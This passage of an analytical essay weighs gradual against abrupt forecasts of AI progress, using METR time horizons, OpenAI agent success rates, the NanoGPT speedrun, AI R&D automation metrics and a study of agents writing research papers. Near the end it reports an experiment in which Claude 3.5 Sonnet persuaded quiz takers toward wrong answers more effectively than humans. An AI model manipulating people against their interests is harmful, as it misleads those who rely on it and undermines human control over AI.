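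The failure multiplies the odds on the theory by 1 − P(*a*), so the more confident people were in the side assumption beforehand, the further those odds fall.

Someone who gives a theory an 80 percent chance of being true puts the odds at 4 to 1 in its favor. If they were 90 percent sure of the side assumption behind a failed prediction, the failure cuts those odds to 0.4 to 1, and the theory's probability drops to 29 percent. If they were only 30 percent sure, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1, and the probability is still 74 percent. After a prediction fails, people are strongly tempted to remember being less sure of the side assumption than they were.

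Jon Dorling, another philosopher, had used similar reasoning in 1979 on a 19th-century puzzle about the Moon's motion. He gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption that tides barely affect the Moon's motion a probability of 0.6. After the prediction failed, the theory's probability was still almost 0.9, while the assumption's had fallen to 0.003. Strevens's formula would have lowered the theory's probability to 0.78. The theory did better in Dorling's calculation because he judged that no rival theory made the observed motion at all likely without a significant tidal effect. Neither side in the AI debate can rely on this protection, since its rivals usually expected the result that counts against it.

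The formula also suggests how to tell a fair adjustment from a convenient one. People should state the side assumption and their confidence in it before the result comes in, because afterwards they can pick whatever confidence protects the theory. They should also be able to check the assumption without relying on the disputed result. If the assumption turns out to have been true, they should count the result against the theory. A late adjustment can still be right, as when Le Verrier proposed Neptune to explain why Uranus had departed from its predicted orbit, but the case for it then depends entirely on the independent check.

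### A thesis that breakthroughs don't weaken

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the causal chain at the core of their thesis "a very weak claim", which is why people who already agree with it find it almost tautological. They state it anyway because it contradicts the expectation of imminent superintelligence, which can seem just as obvious to those who hold it.

They warned readers not to adopt their view just because GPT-5 was disappointing, and wrote that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to doubt it either. This was consistent, and it meant turning down an easy argument. But they also interpreted GPT-5 as a sign that AI companies were moving from models to products and reluctantly accepting that success depends on adoption, so they still treated the release as support for their view. That shift supports their view only if the abrupt view made it less likely, but *AI 2027* also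 forecast fast-growing revenue for the leading company.

An almost tautological claim is compatible with so many outcomes that it makes no particular outcome very likely, so events that fit it add little support. The causal chain would still exist if all of its links together took three years. Predicting that the effects will take decades also requires assuming that firms, laws and habits will adapt to AI about as slowly as they did to earlier technologies.

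People can check whether that assumption is wrong without first settling what superintelligence would do. Narayanan and Kapoor checked it in September 2025. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 percent in a year. These figures could have contradicted their view, and newer ones still could. This part of the gradual view therefore passes all the tests, and it is also the part that isn't tautological.

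Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They add elsewhere that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. But they also apply their argument about outside bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement. These positions are compatible, but because Narayanan and Kapoor give no number, nobody can say how much self-improvement should lower confidence in the gradual view.

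Narayanan was more specific in his September note on Anthropic's automation chart, posted as aisnakeoil. He listed six things that people tend to conflate, with an inequality sign between each one and the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

He is right that none of these implies the next, and the abrupt view needs an argument for every step. If each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, someone who had seen only delegation should put the probability of an explosion at 33 percent. Once progress has sped up, the same calculation gives 64 percent. People who use the list to stay calm must therefore become less calm as companies move along it, rather than cite the remaining steps as a reason to stay just as calm as before.

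METR's November assessment is the first real test of this. Most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace probably came from AI, even though none of the company's research tasks had reached the highest level of automation in the chart Narayanan was discussing. So progress seems to have sped up before companies automated the whole process. This doesn't contradict Narayanan's inequality signs, but it means an unfinished earlier stage doesn't rule out a later one.

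How much the assessment should weaken his view depends on another of his assumptions. In the same note, he argues that real scientific progress can't be measured as it happens and becomes clear only in retrospect. He said this before METR published, so he didn't invent it to explain the result away. But it fails the other two tests for now, because any measured acceleration could turn out not to be real progress, and nobody could show otherwise for years. He was more careful with another possible excuse, his own group's finding that AI agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research. He chose not to rely on it because companies might soon fix those weaknesses.

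### Forecast dates that move

The abrupt camp has made more specific forecasts, so it has had more to revise. The joint essay in Asterisk gives the dates by which three of the people behind *AI 2027* thought strong AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

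If strong AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, seven months without it should move the median seven months later. These medians moved two to four years later, so most of the change must have had other causes. The essay mentions recent events and improvements to the forecasters' model.

A year later the dates had moved back, though the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is for a superhuman AI researcher. That is an easier milestone than strong AGI, so 2027 is not comparable with the 2030s dates in the table. It is fairer to compare those dates with the 35 to 65 percent chance they gave that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts for something close to strong AGI are therefore now at least as early as in April 2025, and some are much earlier.

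Neither revision to the forecast changed its core claim that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The claim survived a slow 2025 because the date moved later, then gained support when the date moved earlier after a fast 2026. The slow year should also have lowered the forecasters' confidence that an explosion will happen at all, and median dates alone don't show whether it did. This is a better criticism than saying that a forecast which moves both ways can never fail. People who only wanted to protect a theory would have little reason to bring the date forward again, since an early date is easier to refute.

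The new forecast is much easier to prove wrong, because a superhuman AI researcher will either exist by the end of 2027 or not. Its only exception is a "substantial deliberate slowdown". That exception was stated in advance, and outsiders can see whether companies slow down. To keep the test fair, a slowdown should excuse only a delay of about the same length. A six-week pause in training, for example, can't explain why a forecast was off by two years.

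The correction to the *AI 2027* graph of time horizons was also probably fair, because one can check the calculation without knowing what GPT-5 scored. It looked convenient because the forecasters found the error only after people had used the graph against them, as a commenter did in the thread posted by tdo.

The abrupt camp explains the small economic effects of AI so far in two ways. The more common explanation is that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold at which it transforms the economy. This fits what the *AI 2027* team had already agreed in the Asterisk essay, that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI arrived. Weak productivity figures therefore neither support nor weaken their view. The explanation becomes circular if the only sign of having passed the threshold is a large economic effect. Lifland and his co-authors avoid this problem by defining a superhuman AI researcher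 by whether an AI company would be willing to replace all of its human researchers, which could be observed before the economy changes.

The other explanation for missing effects is that companies keep their best models to themselves for a while. They do, but if they release models six months after training them, secrecy can explain only about six months of missing effects. Outsiders also can't check this explanation properly, because they have only the redacted version of METR's assessment.

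### Twelve minutes or two hours

Naam gave both camps the same data to explain. His extrapolation from benchmarks puts the time horizon for September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But the extrapolation is for the frontier of AI. His better-known ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's figures with estimates for the same models.

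The data fit the skeptical position Naam had already taken in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which is a reason to check his numbers but not to dismiss them.

OpenAI's own descriptions seem hard to reconcile with 12 minutes. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the difference comes from what counts as success. METR's time horizon measures what an AI does alone, while OpenAI's intern can ask for help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

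OpenAI reported in November how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's equation can turn them into rough time horizons. The calculation below replaces each range with its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits METR's curve through both points.

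| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

This supports Naam's claim. The 80 percent horizon is close to his 12 minutes, and it hardly grew in seven months. But the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, compared with about every 3.6 months on METR's own tasks. People can cite the same four numbers as evidence of near-stagnation or of fast exponential growth, depending on the success rate they choose. These numbers better support the growth at 50 percent, because estimating the 80 percent horizon requires extending the curve to tasks ten times shorter than those in the data.

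Each camp can also make the numbers fit its view by adding one assumption. One objection Naam discusses is that some of the tasks were impossible. An agent can't make a bad research idea work, for example, or finish a job without access to the right files. If 40 percent of the tasks were impossible (an invented figure), agents' success on the possible tasks in the shorter range would have risen from 38 to 77 percent, and their 50 percent horizon on possible tasks from about 1.9 hours to 7.4. That horizon would have doubled every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's rate. The full set of tasks would have no 80 percent horizon, since even a perfect agent could complete only 60 percent of them.

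The only merit of the 40 percent is that it makes the curve about equally steep in March and October. People on the gradual side can do something similar with the choice of tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed, so its researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26 to 72 percent, overall success would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

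The mix could also have changed in the other direction. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were more often handing agents higher-level and longer work, which could hide some of the agents' improvement.

The suspicions that some tasks were impossible and that the mix of tasks changed are both reasonable, and OpenAI could test them with data it already has. It could give skilled people a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. If people completed nearly all of them, the abrupt camp could no longer attribute the failures to impossible tasks. OpenAI could also run its October agents on a sample of tasks from March. If their success rate still doubled, the gradual camp would have to accept that agents are quickly getting better at real research. Until someone runs these tests, neither camp should treat its assumption as an explanation of the data.

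Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could be true, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. But an Anthropic lead wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than their benchmark scores suggest.

Both camps expected some gap between scores and usefulness when they wrote the Asterisk essay, but the *AI 2027* team expected a smaller one. It also relied more on these tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A 33-fold gap therefore counts more against the abrupt camp's view. But neither camp had said how large a gap it expected, so the result doesn't contradict a specific forecast from either.

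The abrupt camp's best reply is still that research can speed up even while AI fails at many long tasks. The camp shifted toward measures of speed-up three months before Naam's article, so it wasn't responding to him. Interviews in OpenAI's November report suggest that AI's role in research may be growing quickly. Staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgment. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. Either side could cite only the parts of this evidence that support its view.

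### Does a causal framework need dates?

When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, got no scenario, and considered this a flaw in their framework. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. They think people's choices could lead to very different futures, so their thesis is partly advice about what to choose. They also compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

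A theory can be tested without predicting dates, which is a good defense of the gradual view's causal chain. Geologists can't use plate tectonics to predict the date of the next large earthquake, but they can test the theory in other ways, such as by checking whether the sea floor gets older with distance from the ridges where it forms. Similarly, if the gradual view is right, firms that reorganize around AI should gain much more than firms that only buy it, and large economic effects should come years after the capabilities that make them possible. If such effects regularly followed new capabilities within months in many industries, the view would be wrong, whether that happened in 2028 or 2048.

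Even if this defends Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of causes, their advice still depends on the speed of deployment. They argue that because effects depend on deployment, people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities develop. That holds only if deployment is slow enough for people to respond. If the chain takes thirty years to work through, there is time to change laws and institutions, but three years might not be enough.

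Forecasters who do give numbers leave themselves less room for this kind of dispute. In January 2026, for example, Cotra published a forecast of time horizons that named the measure, the date and a range. Seven weeks later she announced that it already looked much too low, though she could have defended it by pointing to the noise in the newest measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor have proposed something similar for their own view. They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They wrote that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about slow adoption much more severely than anything so far. For the test to be fair, they would have to say in advance how long after each threshold they expect large effects to appear.

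## Observations that would separate the two views

A warning system like the one Narayanan and Kapoor propose can test their view only if the abrupt view implies a different outcome once AI crosses a threshold. Saturated benchmarks don't meet this requirement, because they are almost equally likely under both views.

A useful observation must also come early, which rules out the arrival of strong AGI. It should be hard to explain away with an assumption added afterwards, so observers have to measure the obvious alternative explanations, such as extra chips or an easier mix of tasks.

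Finally, outsiders must be able to check the observation. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Ten days is enough to score a model, but five tasks can't show how fast a company's research is progressing.

These requirements conflict. The two views differ most about what happens inside AI companies, which is where outsiders can observe the least. Economic indicators are public, but they respond late.

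### A pace that keeps rising

The doubling of pace already measured at Anthropic fits both views, since a better training method could double the pace once. A second and third increase, without faster growth in computing power, would be much harder to explain under the gradual view.

Anthropic's safety policy already includes part of this test. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must plausibly be due to AI and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. But a company crosses this threshold only once, so it would need further thresholds to show whether the pace is still rising.

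The next threshold should be well above the present pace. METR's current estimate is about 2. If a later estimate has the same error, the two error ranges will stop overlapping only when the later estimate reaches 4.5. The fast run calculated earlier for the takeoff models reaches that level in about September 2028. A smaller rise might be convincing if METR used the same methods at the same company, because some of the errors would then cancel.

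Proponents of the gradual view could reasonably reply that computing power would still be growing, even at a constant rate, and that the gains might depend on that growth, as Davidson allows. The randomized computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose could help test this.

### A public record of small discoveries

Outsiders can watch one small part of AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas also work at much larger scales. Chinese developers adopted Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, for the models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

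METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sort the records by how deep the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderately difficult changes, such as moving to a better software library, together made training 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas multiplied that speed by only about 1.5. This is evidence against the view that AI can't speed up research much without great creativity.

However, many of those easy gains came from catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A leading AI company can't make gains by catching up, so its progress probably depends more on new ideas than the overall total suggests.

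Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four was based on a deep idea, but most recent human records weren't either. If, say, a fifth of recent records were based on deep ideas, four picked at random would include none of those 41 percent of the time. One agent did find that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had noticed.

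The record has other confounders:

- It shows only the attempts that worked, and it doesn't show what the agents' runs cost.
- Models may have seen the winning ideas in their training data.
- Nobody knows how much the human partners steered the agents.
- A trick that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one.

METR tried to account for the missing costs by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people improve the program more cheaply than an agent does. It interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,400. It then ran six expensive agent runs, which had horizons between zero and about $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

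This measure could eventually help to separate the two views. If agents achieved more than people for the same money at every budget, there would be no horizon left to measure. If that happened across all of AI research, many people would say that AI had automated it. The same result on the speedrun alone would mean much less, since a company can train its models on a public contest. The measure also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

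### Research that no longer needs people

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows. They recommend using several together because none is reliable alone. These five bear most directly on whether research still needs people:

| Metric | What would suggest automation | What else could cause it |
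|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, from tracking software | Less time on research tasks, more on checking | A change in what people count as research |
| Number of researchers | Falling headcount with steady progress | Budget cuts or a merger |
| Use of computing power | A larger share for running AI inside the company | Cheaper or more wasteful use of AI |
| Capital share, or computing costs as a share of research spending | A rising share | A larger training run |
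| Actions AI may take without human approval | A longer list | A company that accepts more risk |

The last column rests mostly on reasoning, and the capital share shows why it matters. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff, so its capital share is 80 percent. If it adds a $10 billion training run, the share rises to 90 percent, even though its researchers do the same work as before.

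Chan and colleagues think companies could report headcount, computing use and capital share fairly easily. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. But headcount and spending are weak evidence about the last few percent of human work, which the two sides disagree about.

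Existing measures have the same weakness. According to The Rundown AI, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent six months later. Even a rise this fast is consistent with both views, because "leading" still means working under human supervision and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If that trade would leave the team's output unchanged, agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6). But the question was hypothetical, and people who would give up 40 percent of their colleagues might still refuse to give up 95 percent.

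Recorded hours may never approach zero, because researchers will presumably keep working full weeks whatever AI does. A better test is whether their work still makes a difference. One of the 14 metrics is the share of AI-generated research output with defects, broken down by how closely people oversaw it. Companies probably check their riskiest work most closely, so a simple comparison could make oversight look useless or even harmful. To avoid this, they would have to assign the level of oversight at random, starting with work where mistakes would do little harm.

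If projects with almost no human involvement went as well and as fast as those with more, both in choosing research directions and in writing code, the gradual view would lose its main argument about research. Its supporters could still say that people had moved on to new, more important work, but they would have to name that work and show that research slows down without it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, so relevant evidence could come within about two years.

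### Work without quick feedback

AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so strong results on tasks a computer can't check would remove one of the gradual side's best explanations for the successes so far. METR's November 2026 tests included two such tasks. One was the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, in which METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

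Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". People who expect gradual progress can cite the borderline rating, while those who expect an abrupt change can cite the improvement over the year. Neither side can say how far "borderline" is from useful, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

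A larger test came from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), whose members hold a range of views about AI's future and try to give early warning of new abilities, as *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

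Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on the conference's six-point scale, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents were much better at engineering than at research judgment, which was poor. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with very little human help. But one planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests that couldn't have supported those ideas. Both also finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a paper's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

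Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30 percent, so its failure to do so was not very surprising. The agents' engineering ability was more surprising. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did not get stuck.

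Two papers are too few to show much. Agents that could succeed at 30 percent of such projects would still fail both 49 percent of the time. Nine failures in a row would be needed to reject a 30 percent success rate at the usual 5 percent level. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. However, a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

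The study leaves unresolved whether AI can reliably tell good research from bad, which may matter more than the grades. If it can, companies could use its verdicts as a training signal, and AI's research judgment might then improve as quickly as its programming did. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers, so the rejections barely help distinguish a discerning reviewer from a merely harsh one. A simple test would be to give the same reviewer the human authors' papers mixed with weak ones.

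Both sides already have replies. People who expect abrupt change can say that newer models would do better, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, among others. Another possible reply is that AI companies may not need this kind of research, because they make much of their progress by improving measurable scores. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions.

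If the agents start to succeed, those who hold the gradual view can point to the other bottlenecks discussed earlier. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same study, also mentions bottlenecks that nobody has recognized yet. An unrecognized bottleneck is always possible, so it can't count as an explanation until someone identifies it.

### Learning on the job

A new employee can learn a firm's unwritten rules from a few corrections and still remember them a month later. If AI could do this in deployment, it would weaken the argument that progress outside the laboratory has to wait for years of experience.

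Suppose a hospital treats 5,000 patients a year and one in 500 has a rare complication, so it sees about ten cases a year. An AI that needs 100 examples to learn to handle the complication would need about ten years of data, while an AI that needs only three would need less than four months. Even with the second AI, institutions could still be slow to change.

The CRUX agents fell far short of this. They ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length, and they repeated the same mistake through many rounds of criticism. This happened within a single project, so we can learn even less from it about whether a model can keep a lesson from one project to the next.

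An outside group could test this by writing procedures for an imaginary company, so that no model could have seen them in training. It would count how many corrections an AI and a new employee each needed, and test both again weeks later on cases that apply the same rules in unfamiliar ways. The second test matters because an AI that looks up its old notes can repeat an answer without having learned the skill.

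Evidence that models can learn from a handful of examples would favor the abrupt view only moderately, because firms might still reorganize slowly. AI research might also speed up greatly without this ability, since AI companies can generate millions of practice problems in programming.

### Fields where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people or bring lawsuits. If hospitals, for example, let AI make treatment decisions on its own within a year or two of its becoming able to do so, that would contradict their view. Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion would not, because they are still responsible for the decision.

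Part of the delay is statistical and doesn't depend on how cautious people are. To be 95 percent confident that serious errors happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without any. A large hospital chain could collect that many quickly if errors become obvious within a day, but if harm takes five years to appear, the trial must last at least five years, and greater intelligence can't shorten it.

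People who expect faster adoption can answer that tests on old records or in simulations could show that an AI works. The sepsis tool described earlier is a reason to be cautious about such tests. They might be trustworthy for a much better AI, but hospitals would first have to compare its results on old records with its results on new patients.

To count as evidence, fast adoption would also have to result from the technology itself rather than outside pressure. A government could remove liability for AI by law, for example, or a shortage of doctors could force hospitals to take risks. The strongest evidence would be rapid adoption in several countries with different laws, without a later rise in accidents. Not seeing this pattern would do little to separate the two views for now, because the abrupt camp also expects AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives.

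### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are unusual because they specify a limit on AI's capabilities.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 70 percent. A perfect forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21, while a person who says 60 percent has 0.22. The perfect forecaster's advantage is only 0.01, and it would take about 340 such elections to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

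But some of what looks like chance may be the forecaster's ignorance. Suppose half of these candidates really have a 90 percent chance and the other half 50 percent. A forecaster who can tell them apart has an expected score of 0.17, a much larger gain over 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor are making a prediction about whether such hidden patterns exist.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasts. The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Catching up wouldn't refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor say only that AI won't do meaningfully better. Their prediction is also about teams of trained people with simple software tools, who are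 harder to beat than individuals. ForecastBench also covers many subjects besides geopolitics.

The prediction about persuasion already looks weaker. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human volunteers try to steer people toward right or wrong answers in an online quiz. The volunteers earned bonuses for succeeding. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, so believing bad advice cost them money. Claude was better than the volunteers at persuading them to choose wrong answers. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the volunteers weren't trained persuaders and a wrong quiz answer costs far less than handing over one's savings, but the model tested is now very old.

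If both predictions failed, the causal account of how invention leads to institutional change would mostly still hold, because an AI's skill at predicting elections doesn't make a hospital reorganize faster. The failures would instead weaken the argument that many fields leave little room to exceed human performance, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to doubt that superhuman ability would bring great power.

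A failed prediction about persuasion could weaken the gradual view more than a failed prediction about forecasting. The gradual view's case for human control assumes that people decide how much power to give AI, and an AI that could persuade people to act against their own interests could influence that decision. It might also speed up adoption by persuading managers and officials. A failed prediction about persuasion would therefore count somewhat against the gradual view on both control and speed, but neither prediction is a good test of whether AI research will accelerate.

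### Odds and dates

The table gives a deadline for each observation and the chance that it happens by then under each view. These chances and the likelihood ratios calculated from them reflect the author's judgment, and readers should substitute their own estimates. A ratio above 1 favors the abrupt view. Each observation has a second ratio that applies if it hasn't happened by the deadline.

Multiplying the ratios together would be a mistake because the observations aren't independent. For example, a company whose research no longer needed people would probably also show a rising pace.

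| Observation and deadline | Abrupt view | Gradual view | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen | Main escape route | Likely date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's AI progress reaches 4.5 times its old pace without faster growth in computing power (end of 2028) | Keeps rising; 40% | Levels off; 4% | 10 | 0.63 | Gains depend on ever larger training runs | 2028 |
| Removing nearly all human input doesn't slow or worsen AI research (end of 2028) | People become unnecessary; 35% | People remain a bottleneck; 5% | 7 | 0.68 | People have moved to new, more important work | 2028, if companies run the trials |
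| Experts accept most agent papers in at least nine tests like CRUX's (end of 2027) | Judgment improves quickly; 60% | Judgment improves more slowly; 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | Other bottlenecks remain, or AI companies don't need such research | 2027 |
| AI learns unfamiliar work from as few corrections as a new employee, and retains it (end of 2028) | Somewhat likely; 50% | Less likely; 25% | 2 | 0.67 | The AI had seen similar work in training | 2027 to 2028 |
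| AI makes high-liability decisions alone in several countries within two years of becoming capable (end of 2029) | Mostly after strong AGI; 20% | Years of trials first; 4% | 5 | 0.83 | Governments changed the law, or shortages forced the change | 2029 or later |
| AI clearly outperforms trained teams at geopolitical forecasting (end of 2028) | Somewhat likely; 50% | Less likely; 30% | 1.7 | 0.71 | The questions were too easy or too few | 2027 to 2028 |
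| AI clearly outperforms trained people at persuading others against their own interests (end of 2028) | Somewhat likely; 50% | Less likely; 35% | 1.4 | 0.77 | The stakes in the experiment were too small | 2027 |
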